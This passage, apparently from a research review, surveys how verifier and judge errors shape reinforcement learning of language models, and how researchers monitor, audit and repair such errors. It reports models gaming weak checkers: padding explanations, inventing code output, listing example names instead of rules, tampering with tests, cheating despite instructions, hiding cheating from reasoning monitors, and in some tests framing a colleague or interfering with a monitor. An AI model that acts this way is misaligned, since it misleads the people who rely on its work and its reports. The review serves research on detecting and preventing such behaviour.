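Training can still move the policy in the right direction, because group-relative updates compare each reward with the group's average, here 0.135. A right answer earns 0.8 on average, or 0.665 above that, and a wrong one earns 0.1, or 0.035 below. With a perfect verifier, the gaps would be 0.95 and 0.05, so the verifier's errors multiply both by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors raise from 0.22 to 0.34. In this example, the resulting signal is about 45%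 as strong as it would be with a perfect verifier.

In theory, then, as long as J is positive, random errors only slow learning. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%; it reached 75.9% with correct rewards.

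Errors do more harm in some other models and set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4. Training runs also have a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. And J treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which they may not be. In one coding experiment in the survey, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With a J of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. However, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of grade-school maths problems in which false negatives did more damage.

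### Right answers rejected, wrong programs accepted

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of right answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, and most of these differed from the answer key only in language, formatting or notation.

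How often a checker rejects correct answers also depends heavily on its settings. In another audit, researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% with the strictest configuration to 95.2% with the most lenient. They also found a checker that gives false positives, accepting whole numbers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

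Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong programs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated search found a wrong fix that passed the tests. Adding stricter tests can cause correct programs to be rejected. When a language model wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

These are tendencies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Language models used as judges, for example, mostly err by accepting wrong answers. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect comparison with it gives the wrong reward. The survey cites a finding that wrong reference programs affect 11% of HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems.

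### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The calculation with J assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose the verifier from the hard-problem example always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of all wrong answers, and rejects all the others. The error rates and J stay the same. But this kind of wrong answer gets a reward of 1 every time, while a right answer gets 0.8 on average. It is also nearly twice as common as the right answer before training (9.5% of answers against 5%), so training reinforces it more strongly.

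Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference by adding errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They trained two base models for 500 steps with each kind of error and tested them on 500 new questions:

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
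| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

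Before training, the two models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of questions correctly. Random verifier errors lowered accuracy by a few percentage points, or by up to 13.5 for OLMo. When the verifier rejected a common answer format, accuracy hardly changed because the models stopped using that format. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misidentified.

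The two keyword errors differ so much because each word came with different behaviour. Models that learned to use the polite word still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly, but learning stopped once nearly every answer contained the word and so earned the same reward. Models that learned to name the programming language began to write code they couldn't run and then made up its output. Training rewarded these invented results, so the models lost the arithmetic ability they had started with.

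To study this more systematically, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They recorded how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. A common phrase led to collapse if it went with wrong answers and to a plateau if it went with right ones. A rare phrase that went with wrong answers did little harm, because training on the remaining correct rewards made it rarer still. Two phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers before training, but one appeared in 12.8% of answers and the other in 5.9%. Accuracy ended at 2% with the more common phrase and 89% with the rarer one.

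An error rate measured before training doesn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, so that only errors on one side of the right answer passed. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models ended up worse. The harm also depends on the policy. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never used the name of the programming language, so the error that ruined the base models did not affect it.

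Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the damage from errors that had caused a plateau. Preventing a collapse required one at every second step, and even then the models mostly kept using the trigger, but combined it with correct arithmetic.

The errors in these experiments were artificial and the task was simple. Arunkumar and colleagues studied more realistic flaws in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly. Their 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the factors behind the decision. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited factors were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight factors when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell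 from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.87.

One study found that an audit before training could predict which verifiers the policy would exploit. The audit gives each verifier pairs of prepared explanations and records how often the verifier prefers the worse one, and whether it tends to score explanations too high or too low. The policy exploited the verifiers that overrated something it could easily do more of. The amount of damage varied between set-ups, so the audit predicts the type of failure better than its size.

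### Does training amplify cheating or inherit it?

Researchers have found that when a model already writes some wrong programs that pass its tests, training sometimes makes them more common and sometimes leaves their share unchanged.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied real gaps in a real test suite and preregistered the main comparisons, committing to them before seeing the data. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, or about 105 each in an extended version. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps.

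The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but barely changed what the models could do. On new problems, models trained with the extra tests scored 0.2 points higher than those trained without them, with a difference of more than about 0.75 points ruled out at 95% confidence. Throughout training, about 15% of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones.

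Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models and found that they already made the same mistakes. Nine of 11 frequent wrong results were at least as common among the untrained model's passing programs as among the trained model's. These checks were not among the preregistered comparisons, but they fit the idea that the trained model inherits these errors rather than learning them during training. Results were similar for two other small models, and doubling the training length didn't increase the share of false positives.

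This is partly because a right program and a wrong program that both pass earn the same reward, so comparing them does not push the policy toward the wrong one. Wrong programs get all the credit only when no right program in the group passes, which happened in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one pass. The false positives were also less harmful than they looked, because only about 48% of the main model's were definitely wrong. The rest had failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as faulty tests or time limits.

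*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found that training teaches models to cheat. The models had to work out a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", from examples. A weak verifier checked only whether the output gave the right direction for each train in the examples, so a model could also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

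The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with a weak verifier and one with a strict verifier. For the copy trained with the weak verifier, scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept rising while the strict verifier's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that training with a weak verifier can teach a model a shortcut, although it comes from one pair of runs on one type of task.

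The same shortcut also appeared in models already in use. GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini never used it at its lowest reasoning setting, but used it on more than 80 of 1,000 tasks at its highest. Helff and colleagues never saw it in models they believed had not been trained with verifiable rewards. They had to guess how the closed models were trained, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment.

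Other evidence suggests that a little cheating in the starting model can be enough to lead to cheating during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two out of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance only stopped improving.

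### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes an explanation for these conflicting results. A shortcut that works on many prompts is reinforced on all of them, while a wrong answer that passes on only one prompt is penalised on all the others.

Training can leave the share of wrong answers among accepted ones unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy raises the probabilities of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor, because they earn the same reward. If a tenth of the accepted answers are wrong before training, a tenth are still wrong afterwards.

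Real training departs from this because all prompts share one network, so making an answer more likely on one prompt can also make it more likely on others. Suppose a policy passes 40% of the time and gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every prompt. Where the verifier accepts that answer, its reward is 0.6 above average. Where the verifier rejects it, its reward is 0.4 below. If a share u of prompts accept it, the overall push is

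0.6u − 0.4(1 − u) = u − 0.4

The wrong answer therefore becomes more common if it passes on more than 40% of prompts, and less common otherwise. This threshold rises with the policy's pass rate as the policy improves. Once the policy passes 80% of the time, an answer that passes on half the prompts becomes less common instead of more common.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network that learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 questions, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer but kept the verifier's error rate fixed. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when every question had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. The 16% figure varied too much between runs to be a clear increase, but with GRPO the share rose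 by 66 percentage points. When each question had its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the result.

Some errors are much more worth fixing than others. In another experiment, the researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of false positives. One removed a wrong answer that passed on every question, and the other removed wrong answers that each passed on few questions. Accuracy was 8 points higher after the first repair than after the second, or 38 points higher with a larger learning rate. The two repairs would have looked equally good if judged only by the number of errors they removed.

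This could explain why Zhang's results differed from those of Helff and colleagues. A gap in one problem's tests usually lets through a mistake specific to that problem, while listing the examples passes the check on every rule-finding task. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured the relevant quantities in either study, and the studies also differ in model size and type of task. Zhang's false positives held steady, whereas the theory suggests that isolated false positives should become rarer.

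Whether an error survives training depends both on how many prompts accept the wrong answer and on where the model already tends to give it. If the model gives that answer almost only on prompts where the checker accepts it, training rarely penalizes it, and even an error that few prompts share can survive. In the multiplication experiment, the size of each training step also affected whether cheating rose or fell overall, but errors shared by more prompts always survived better than isolated ones unless training broke down.

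### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

The pass rate during training doesn't help developers much in detecting false positives, because it can rise while correct answers become rarer. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 42%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that no method using only the training record can tell whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. The same verifier and policy could exist in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is right and another where some are wrong. The verifier would give the same rewards in both, so training would go the same way and leave the same record. For the same reason, no such method can guarantee that it makes wrong accepted answers rarer without also making some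 right ones rarer.

The proof assumes that developers know nothing about correctness except what they learn from the verifier. They often know more, for example that a list of names isn't a rule, but that knowledge has to come from outside the reward. Moya and colleagues show that checking whether some accepted answers are actually correct can be enough. Their method adds a correction to each update, making known errors less likely and right answers more likely. In a test with a language model whose accuracy had been falling while its reward rose, the correction reversed the fall.

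### Monitoring how coding agents pass their tests

A policy has more ways to cheat when it works as a coding agent than when it answers questions, because it can run commands, edit files and sometimes use the internet. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two defences: removing tasks with unreliable tests before training, and monitoring how the agent gets its result.

Their tasks came from real changes to public software projects. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests checked for requirements missing from the instructions. The team had a language model inspect each task's files and tests and judge whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. Filtering out the bad tasks improved results on two of three software benchmarks and left the third about the same. Many of the tasks a model had never solved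 were badly specified, so a low success rate does not always mean a task is hard.

Filtering doesn't stop an agent from finding an existing solution instead of working one out. Before the monitor was in use, agents did this in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that interfered with the tests or the scoring system succeeded less often than average, probably because the team had already closed the obvious loopholes.

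The monitor records an agent's commands, file edits and internet use, and lowers the reward when they match a known pattern of cheating. After each stretch of training, a language model reviews recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The table compares training with and without the monitor, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
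|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged behaviour | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour ("hacked resolved") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Flagged, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Its pass rate was almost 8 points higher, but over 40% of its passes involved flagged behaviour. Late in that model's training, the test score could stay high even as the share of honest solutions fell sharply.

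*The Verification Horizon* credits the drop from 28.57% to 0.56% to task filtering and monitoring together, but the reported comparison changes only the monitor. The same monitor also measures success, so we can't tell from the figures whether agents learned to cheat in ways it doesn't detect. The rise in unflagged passes is encouraging, though part of it could come from cheating that the monitor missed. Independently checking a sample of those solutions would help settle this. The Qwen Team expects no fixed reward to work indefinitely, because stronger agents will find new weaknesses.

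### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that cheats on programming tests is a worse programmer than its score suggests, but that harm is limited to the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to later researchers' summaries, language models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's own programming environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training never directly rewarded the wider misbehaviour.

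Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models, since outsiders can't inspect Claude or its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming contest problems. They deliberately left three loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. For some models, the prompt included a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. Others learned about the loopholes beforehand from some 70,000 made-up articles, papers and blog posts.

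All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs with the prompt, despite being instructed not to. Of the models that had only read the documents, both OLMo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's gpt-oss models did.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Among the OLMo models that learned to cheat after reading the documents, the rate of misaligned answers averaged between 6% and 13%. Most of that came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was between 15% and 65%. On the other tests it was usually below 10%. For two of the four models, reading the documents had already increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. Cheating can therefore spread to other kinds of misbehaviour in models other than Anthropic's, but how far seems to depend heavily on the model and the training.

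Golechha and colleagues also found that a KL penalty could make cheating harder to detect by reading a model's written reasoning. Models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. These models also misbehaved less elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the models may have memorised the trick without reasoning about it.

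The most direct way to prevent the spread is to close the loopholes. When the researchers repeated the training with the loopholes disabled, most models did better on the tests of framing a colleague and interfering with a monitoring system than those that had learned to cheat. However, developers can only close the loopholes they know about.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that it may cheat, or even asks it to. This is meant to keep the model from learning to associate cheating with breaking rules. Anthropic's results had favoured this approach, but in the replication the prompt that asked for cheating led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour. When a reader pointed out the apparent conflict, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw a conclusion about whether inoculation prompting works.

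## Rewards for work that no test covers and people cannot easily judge

Most of what people ask of AI systems has no answer key or test suite. For some tasks, such as writing an essay or designing a web page, people can tell good work from bad but can't write a program that applies their standards. For others, people can't reliably judge the work themselves. A long proof, a change to thousands of lines of code or a plan for a research project can have a flaw that every expert reviewer misses.

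When no test covers the work but people can judge it competently, the main problem is cost. Developers want something cheaper that imitates those judges, and they can test it by comparing its verdicts with theirs. When no one can judge the work competently, a model that agreed perfectly with people would repeat their mistakes, so developers have to make the evaluators better.

### Turning a judgement into a checklist

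The cheap substitute is usually a language model instructed to grade other models' outputs. Such a judge has predictable biases even when it only has to pick the better of two replies. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark of visual design, cites a 2023 comparison with human judges that examined biases related to a reply's position, its length and whether the judge wrote it. Newer models still show the last of these. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work.

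A rubric reward asks the judge narrower questions:

1. For each prompt, an expert or a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a number of points.
2. The policy writes a reply.
3. The judge decides, criterion by criterion, whether the reply meets it.
4. A program adds up the points, and the share earned is the reward.

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and a rubric gives the reply 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care, 2 for asking about medication and 1 for plain language. A blunt reply that meets the first two criteria scores 7/8. A warm, clear reply that omits urgent care scores at most 3/8, though many people might like it better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found a similar conflict between preference and rubric scores among models answering clinical questions. Some of the models that won the most blinded comparisons had negative average rubric scores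 for harmlessness and accuracy, while some with much better safety scores ranked considerably lower in the comparisons.

The judge can misapply a rubric, and the rubric can leave something out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science ones, measured against a panel of stronger models. As training changed the policy, wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% of the criteria that the judge newly credited on the medical tasks.

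A strong judge showed no such trend. But other judges, who compared replies without seeing the rubric, preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges have their own biases, but the policy had probably learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of things it didn't mention. Better rubrics can partly fix this problem, though a better judge can't. In another experiment in the survey, policies scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they didn't.

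Rubrics can still be worth using for training when they score worse on benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but produced better policies when used for training.

### A judge that uses the web page

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team tested rubrics for judging web pages. A judge received each page's code and screenshots and checked them against an average of 26 criteria per task. About 38% of the criteria concerned whether the page worked, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. Human evaluators agreed with one another more when they used the rubrics, partly because they became less inclined to choose a page that looked impressive but didn't work.

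Over 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models almost as people did. Its rank correlations imply that it ordered 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models the same way. But when it compared two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may account for some of the disagreement. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes much of the error in a ranking of models, but a policy in training learns from scores for individual pages, where the error remains.

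A judge that only reads code and looks at screenshots also can't see whether a form rejects a bad address or a menu opens. The Qwen Team therefore built one that operates the page:

1. A model reads the task and the structure of the page, and plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
2. Software carries out these actions in a real browser and records the screen and any errors.
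3. A judge scores the recording and the code against the rubric.

Planning all the actions at once takes less computation than having an agent decide after every click, and it avoids mistakes that build on earlier ones. But the agent can't adjust the plan to what it sees after the first click.

The researchers trained policies with this interactive judge and with two static ones. Policies trained with the static judges learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The researchers also used the interactive judge to select the best of four pages as training examples for a model, and the model's score in an evaluation by people rose from 78 to 84. This second experiment had no static judge for comparison, so it shows that selecting pages this way helps, but not how much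 of the gain comes from operating the pages.

### How policies exploit judges

Some ways to fool a judge are crude. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock phrases that sound like the start of an argument made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, compared with 6% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase. Developers would notice this immediately, but they are less likely to notice a policy that still does the task while adding whatever its judge overrates.

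Researchers studied this case by planting eight biases in judges and training policies against them. The policies exploited six of the biases, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478. They took longer to find biases that had less to do with the task. An auditing agent that couldn't see the judge flagged all six runs.

Having a judge reason before its verdict helps, but policies can still learn to fool it. In an experiment on tasks without checkable answers, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with the gold judge, but partly by learning to fool it. Their outputs reached a win rate of almost 90% on a public creative-writing test that is also judged by a language model. Using more judges doesn't fully solve the problem either. The survey cites a finding that the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much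 that together they were worth about two independent votes.

### Listening to the person who wanted the work

Rewards can also come from the user's next message. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between senior software engineers at the company and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each engineer's reply as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous turn. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Most were neutral because people who get what they want usually move on to their next request.

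The researchers then trained a model to move away from the kinds of work that engineers had rejected and towards the kinds they had praised. It solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all the conversations. On an internal benchmark the difference was larger, 28.1% against 14.8%. Ignoring the rejected turns gave worse results than imitating them, probably because a rejected turn still contains a lot of sensible code.

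These replies are better evidence than a thumbs-up click because the engineers could try the result in a real project. But even senior engineers complain only about the flaws they discover. A security hole in otherwise working code draws no complaint, and neither a rubric nor a more careful imitation of the engineers' judgement will reveal it.

### Assistants that help people evaluate

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems already trained on easier tasks help people evaluate other systems. A person first trains an agent, A₁, with an ordinary reward model. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a second agent, A₂, which helps to evaluate a third, and so on. An agent can help by summarising a long output, looking up information or solving part of the problem.

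One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would take far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Here the assistants mostly save time. Their other example, an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, also involves flaws that a reader could miss. A chain for it could look like this:

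1. A₁ compares the numbers in a paper with the records of the experiments and lists the mismatches. A person can check each item on the list in a minute, and can plant some errors to see whether A₁ finds them.
2. A₂ reviews whether the experiments support the paper's conclusions. The person judges these reviews, with A₁ confirming that the numbers they rely on are real.
3. A₃ runs the experiments and writes the paper, and the person scores it with the help of A₂'s reviews.

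The person never has to repeat an experiment, but the reward for A₃ now depends on both earlier agents and on whether the person has divided up the evaluation properly. If nobody checks whether a result is new, A₃ can earn a full reward for repeating old results. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the division and another look for anything the division omits.

They also left open whether errors accumulate. Suppose that every level adds wrong evaluations in 2% of cases and carries over the errors of the level below, multiplied by a factor a:

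error at one level = 2% + a × (error at the level below)

If people and agents catch some of the earlier mistakes, so that a is 0.5, the error never exceeds 4%. If a is 1, the error reaches 10% at the fifth level, and if a is 1.5, it reaches 26%. Leike and colleagues hoped to keep errors small by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes. If that works, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned by using induction, the method mathematicians use to prove a statement for all natural numbers.

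Keeping a below 1 may be difficult. A₃ trains on evaluations that A₂ influenced, so any kind of bad paper that A₂ consistently overrates becomes more common. An error that was rare in A₂'s own tests can then affect most of A₃'s papers. Groups of agents help only if the agents make different mistakes, and the overlap among the nine judges suggests that they often make the same ones.

### Critics, graded steps and debate

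A trained critic resembles a single link in such a chain. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a language model, CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them, so the researchers had known flaws to test for. The researchers then used RLHF to train the critic on people's comparisons of critiques. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

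The Qwen Team tried automated reviewing on a much larger scale, with agents that had detailed instructions but no special training as critics. Each agent had to evaluate whole software projects that other models had written from a description. The researchers compared its scores with the results of test suites that they took from the original projects. Over 104 tasks with up to four versions each, the agents made some rather human mistakes:

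- They read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a project that didn't start at all.
- They repaired bugs before scoring the code.
- They made excuses for failed tests.

Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best version from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding even more rules lowered it to 59.6%. With the better instructions, the average loss in test score from picking the wrong version stayed at about 0.09. Still, models trained on examples the agent selected did better than models trained on random ones.

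Grading step by step makes the evaluator's task smaller. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to maths problems as good, bad or neutral. They trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct, and scored a solution by multiplying those probabilities. A solution with ten steps, each given a 98% chance of being correct, scores 82%, but if one step drops to 10%, the score falls to 8%. The reward model then picked one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. It picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

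That experiment selected among existing solutions and didn't train a policy against the reward model. According to Gupta and Joshi, later training experiments went less well. In one, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's solutions, so much of what the policy had learned was a style. In another, a small model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 71% to 31%. The method was safer when researchers used step scores only for problems on which every attempt had failed. The survey also cites a finding that about 20% of the labels in Lightman's dataset are wrong, so people make many mistakes even when they judge one step at a time.

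Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the evaluator an opponent's objections. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and the winning copy is rewarded. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The opponent's role has a parallel in logic, which Leike and colleagues also use for recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes x and a person checks whether x is good. To establish that x withstands every objection y, the person would have to check every y. If a capable opponent chooses the strongest y, the person has to judge only that one.

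Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a story and could quote from it, while the judges had only the question and the arguments. With debate, human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, up from 60% without it, and language models did so 76% of the time, up from 48%. Unlike the evaluators whom a single persuasive model misled, these judges also heard from an opposing debater, who had a reason to point out errors.

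Debate's advantage may be limited to judges who lack information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate worked better than advice from one model that might be arguing for a wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge hadn't seen, but results were mixed on tasks such as maths and programming. Neither study used reinforcement learning to train debaters to win, so they don't show whether debaters trained this way would find arguments that are convincing but false.

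### Is evaluating easier than producing?

All these methods depend on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, at least with help. Leike and colleagues support this assumption with an example from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits each of 100 cities exactly once, using only existing roads, can take an enormous amount of time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip only requires looking up whether its 100 roads exist.

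This works because the trip contains everything needed to confirm it. A large program doesn't contain evidence that it is secure, so a reviewer has to rule out every way it could fail. A research plan is even harder to check, because part of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

The Qwen Team claims that the relationship is reversing for coding agents, because models now write complex programs easily and reliably checking them has become the harder part. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as intended. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular program is hard to check, and programmers can write code that is easier to check. The team's comparison is also slightly unfair, because it compares writing a plausible program with recognising a correct one. Leike and colleagues compared evaluation with producing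 correct behaviour, which is still hard. But developers have to check plausible programs, so the claim fairly describes their practical problem.

There is some direct evidence that checking gets harder as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model checked solutions without access to the right answers. It identified 68% of the wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

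Research proposals are a more demanding test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The team estimates that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

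Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached about that score nearly half the time. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is harder to explain by guessing. But Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

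Some of the models' errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

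The researchers' own results matter just as much for the assumption. Before the discussions, and with judgments at all levels of confidence included, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance, even though they could write such proposals themselves. They had about six minutes per proposal at that stage, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The proposals also all came from the same model, so many may have been about equally good. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody has carried out the projects to see which were worth doing.

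*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 proposals by six models with papers published later. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the models' proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Training on reviewers' approval could improve presentation more than success, because reviewers can see presentation at once but have to guess at success.

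There are still reasonable grounds for optimism, because an evaluator doesn't have to keep up with the producer completely. If a weak model is wrong half the time and a checker misses 32% of its errors, 16% of the model's answers are undetected errors. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the checker misses 83% of its errors, the figure is 8%. Training the model against the checker could undo this improvement, but using the checker only to review finished work doesn't put that training pressure on the model.

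Evaluators also improve along with the models they evaluate. In tests by Lai and colleagues, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering gave an inadequate reason for 3% to 12% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 10% to 21% for the version that doesn't. People can improve too. In *TASTE*, discussion and a focus on confident judgements raised agreement from 53% to 68% before the researchers selected for large differences in score.

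Some work that seems to need expert judgement can be turned into work with a measurable result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, and test them on public benchmarks. The agents reduced all ten problems in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Nobody had to judge the proposals in advance, because the agents could try them out. But benchmarks, like reward models, are proxies, and much safety research has no benchmark. Baig and colleagues give the example of forecasting the risks from future AI systems.
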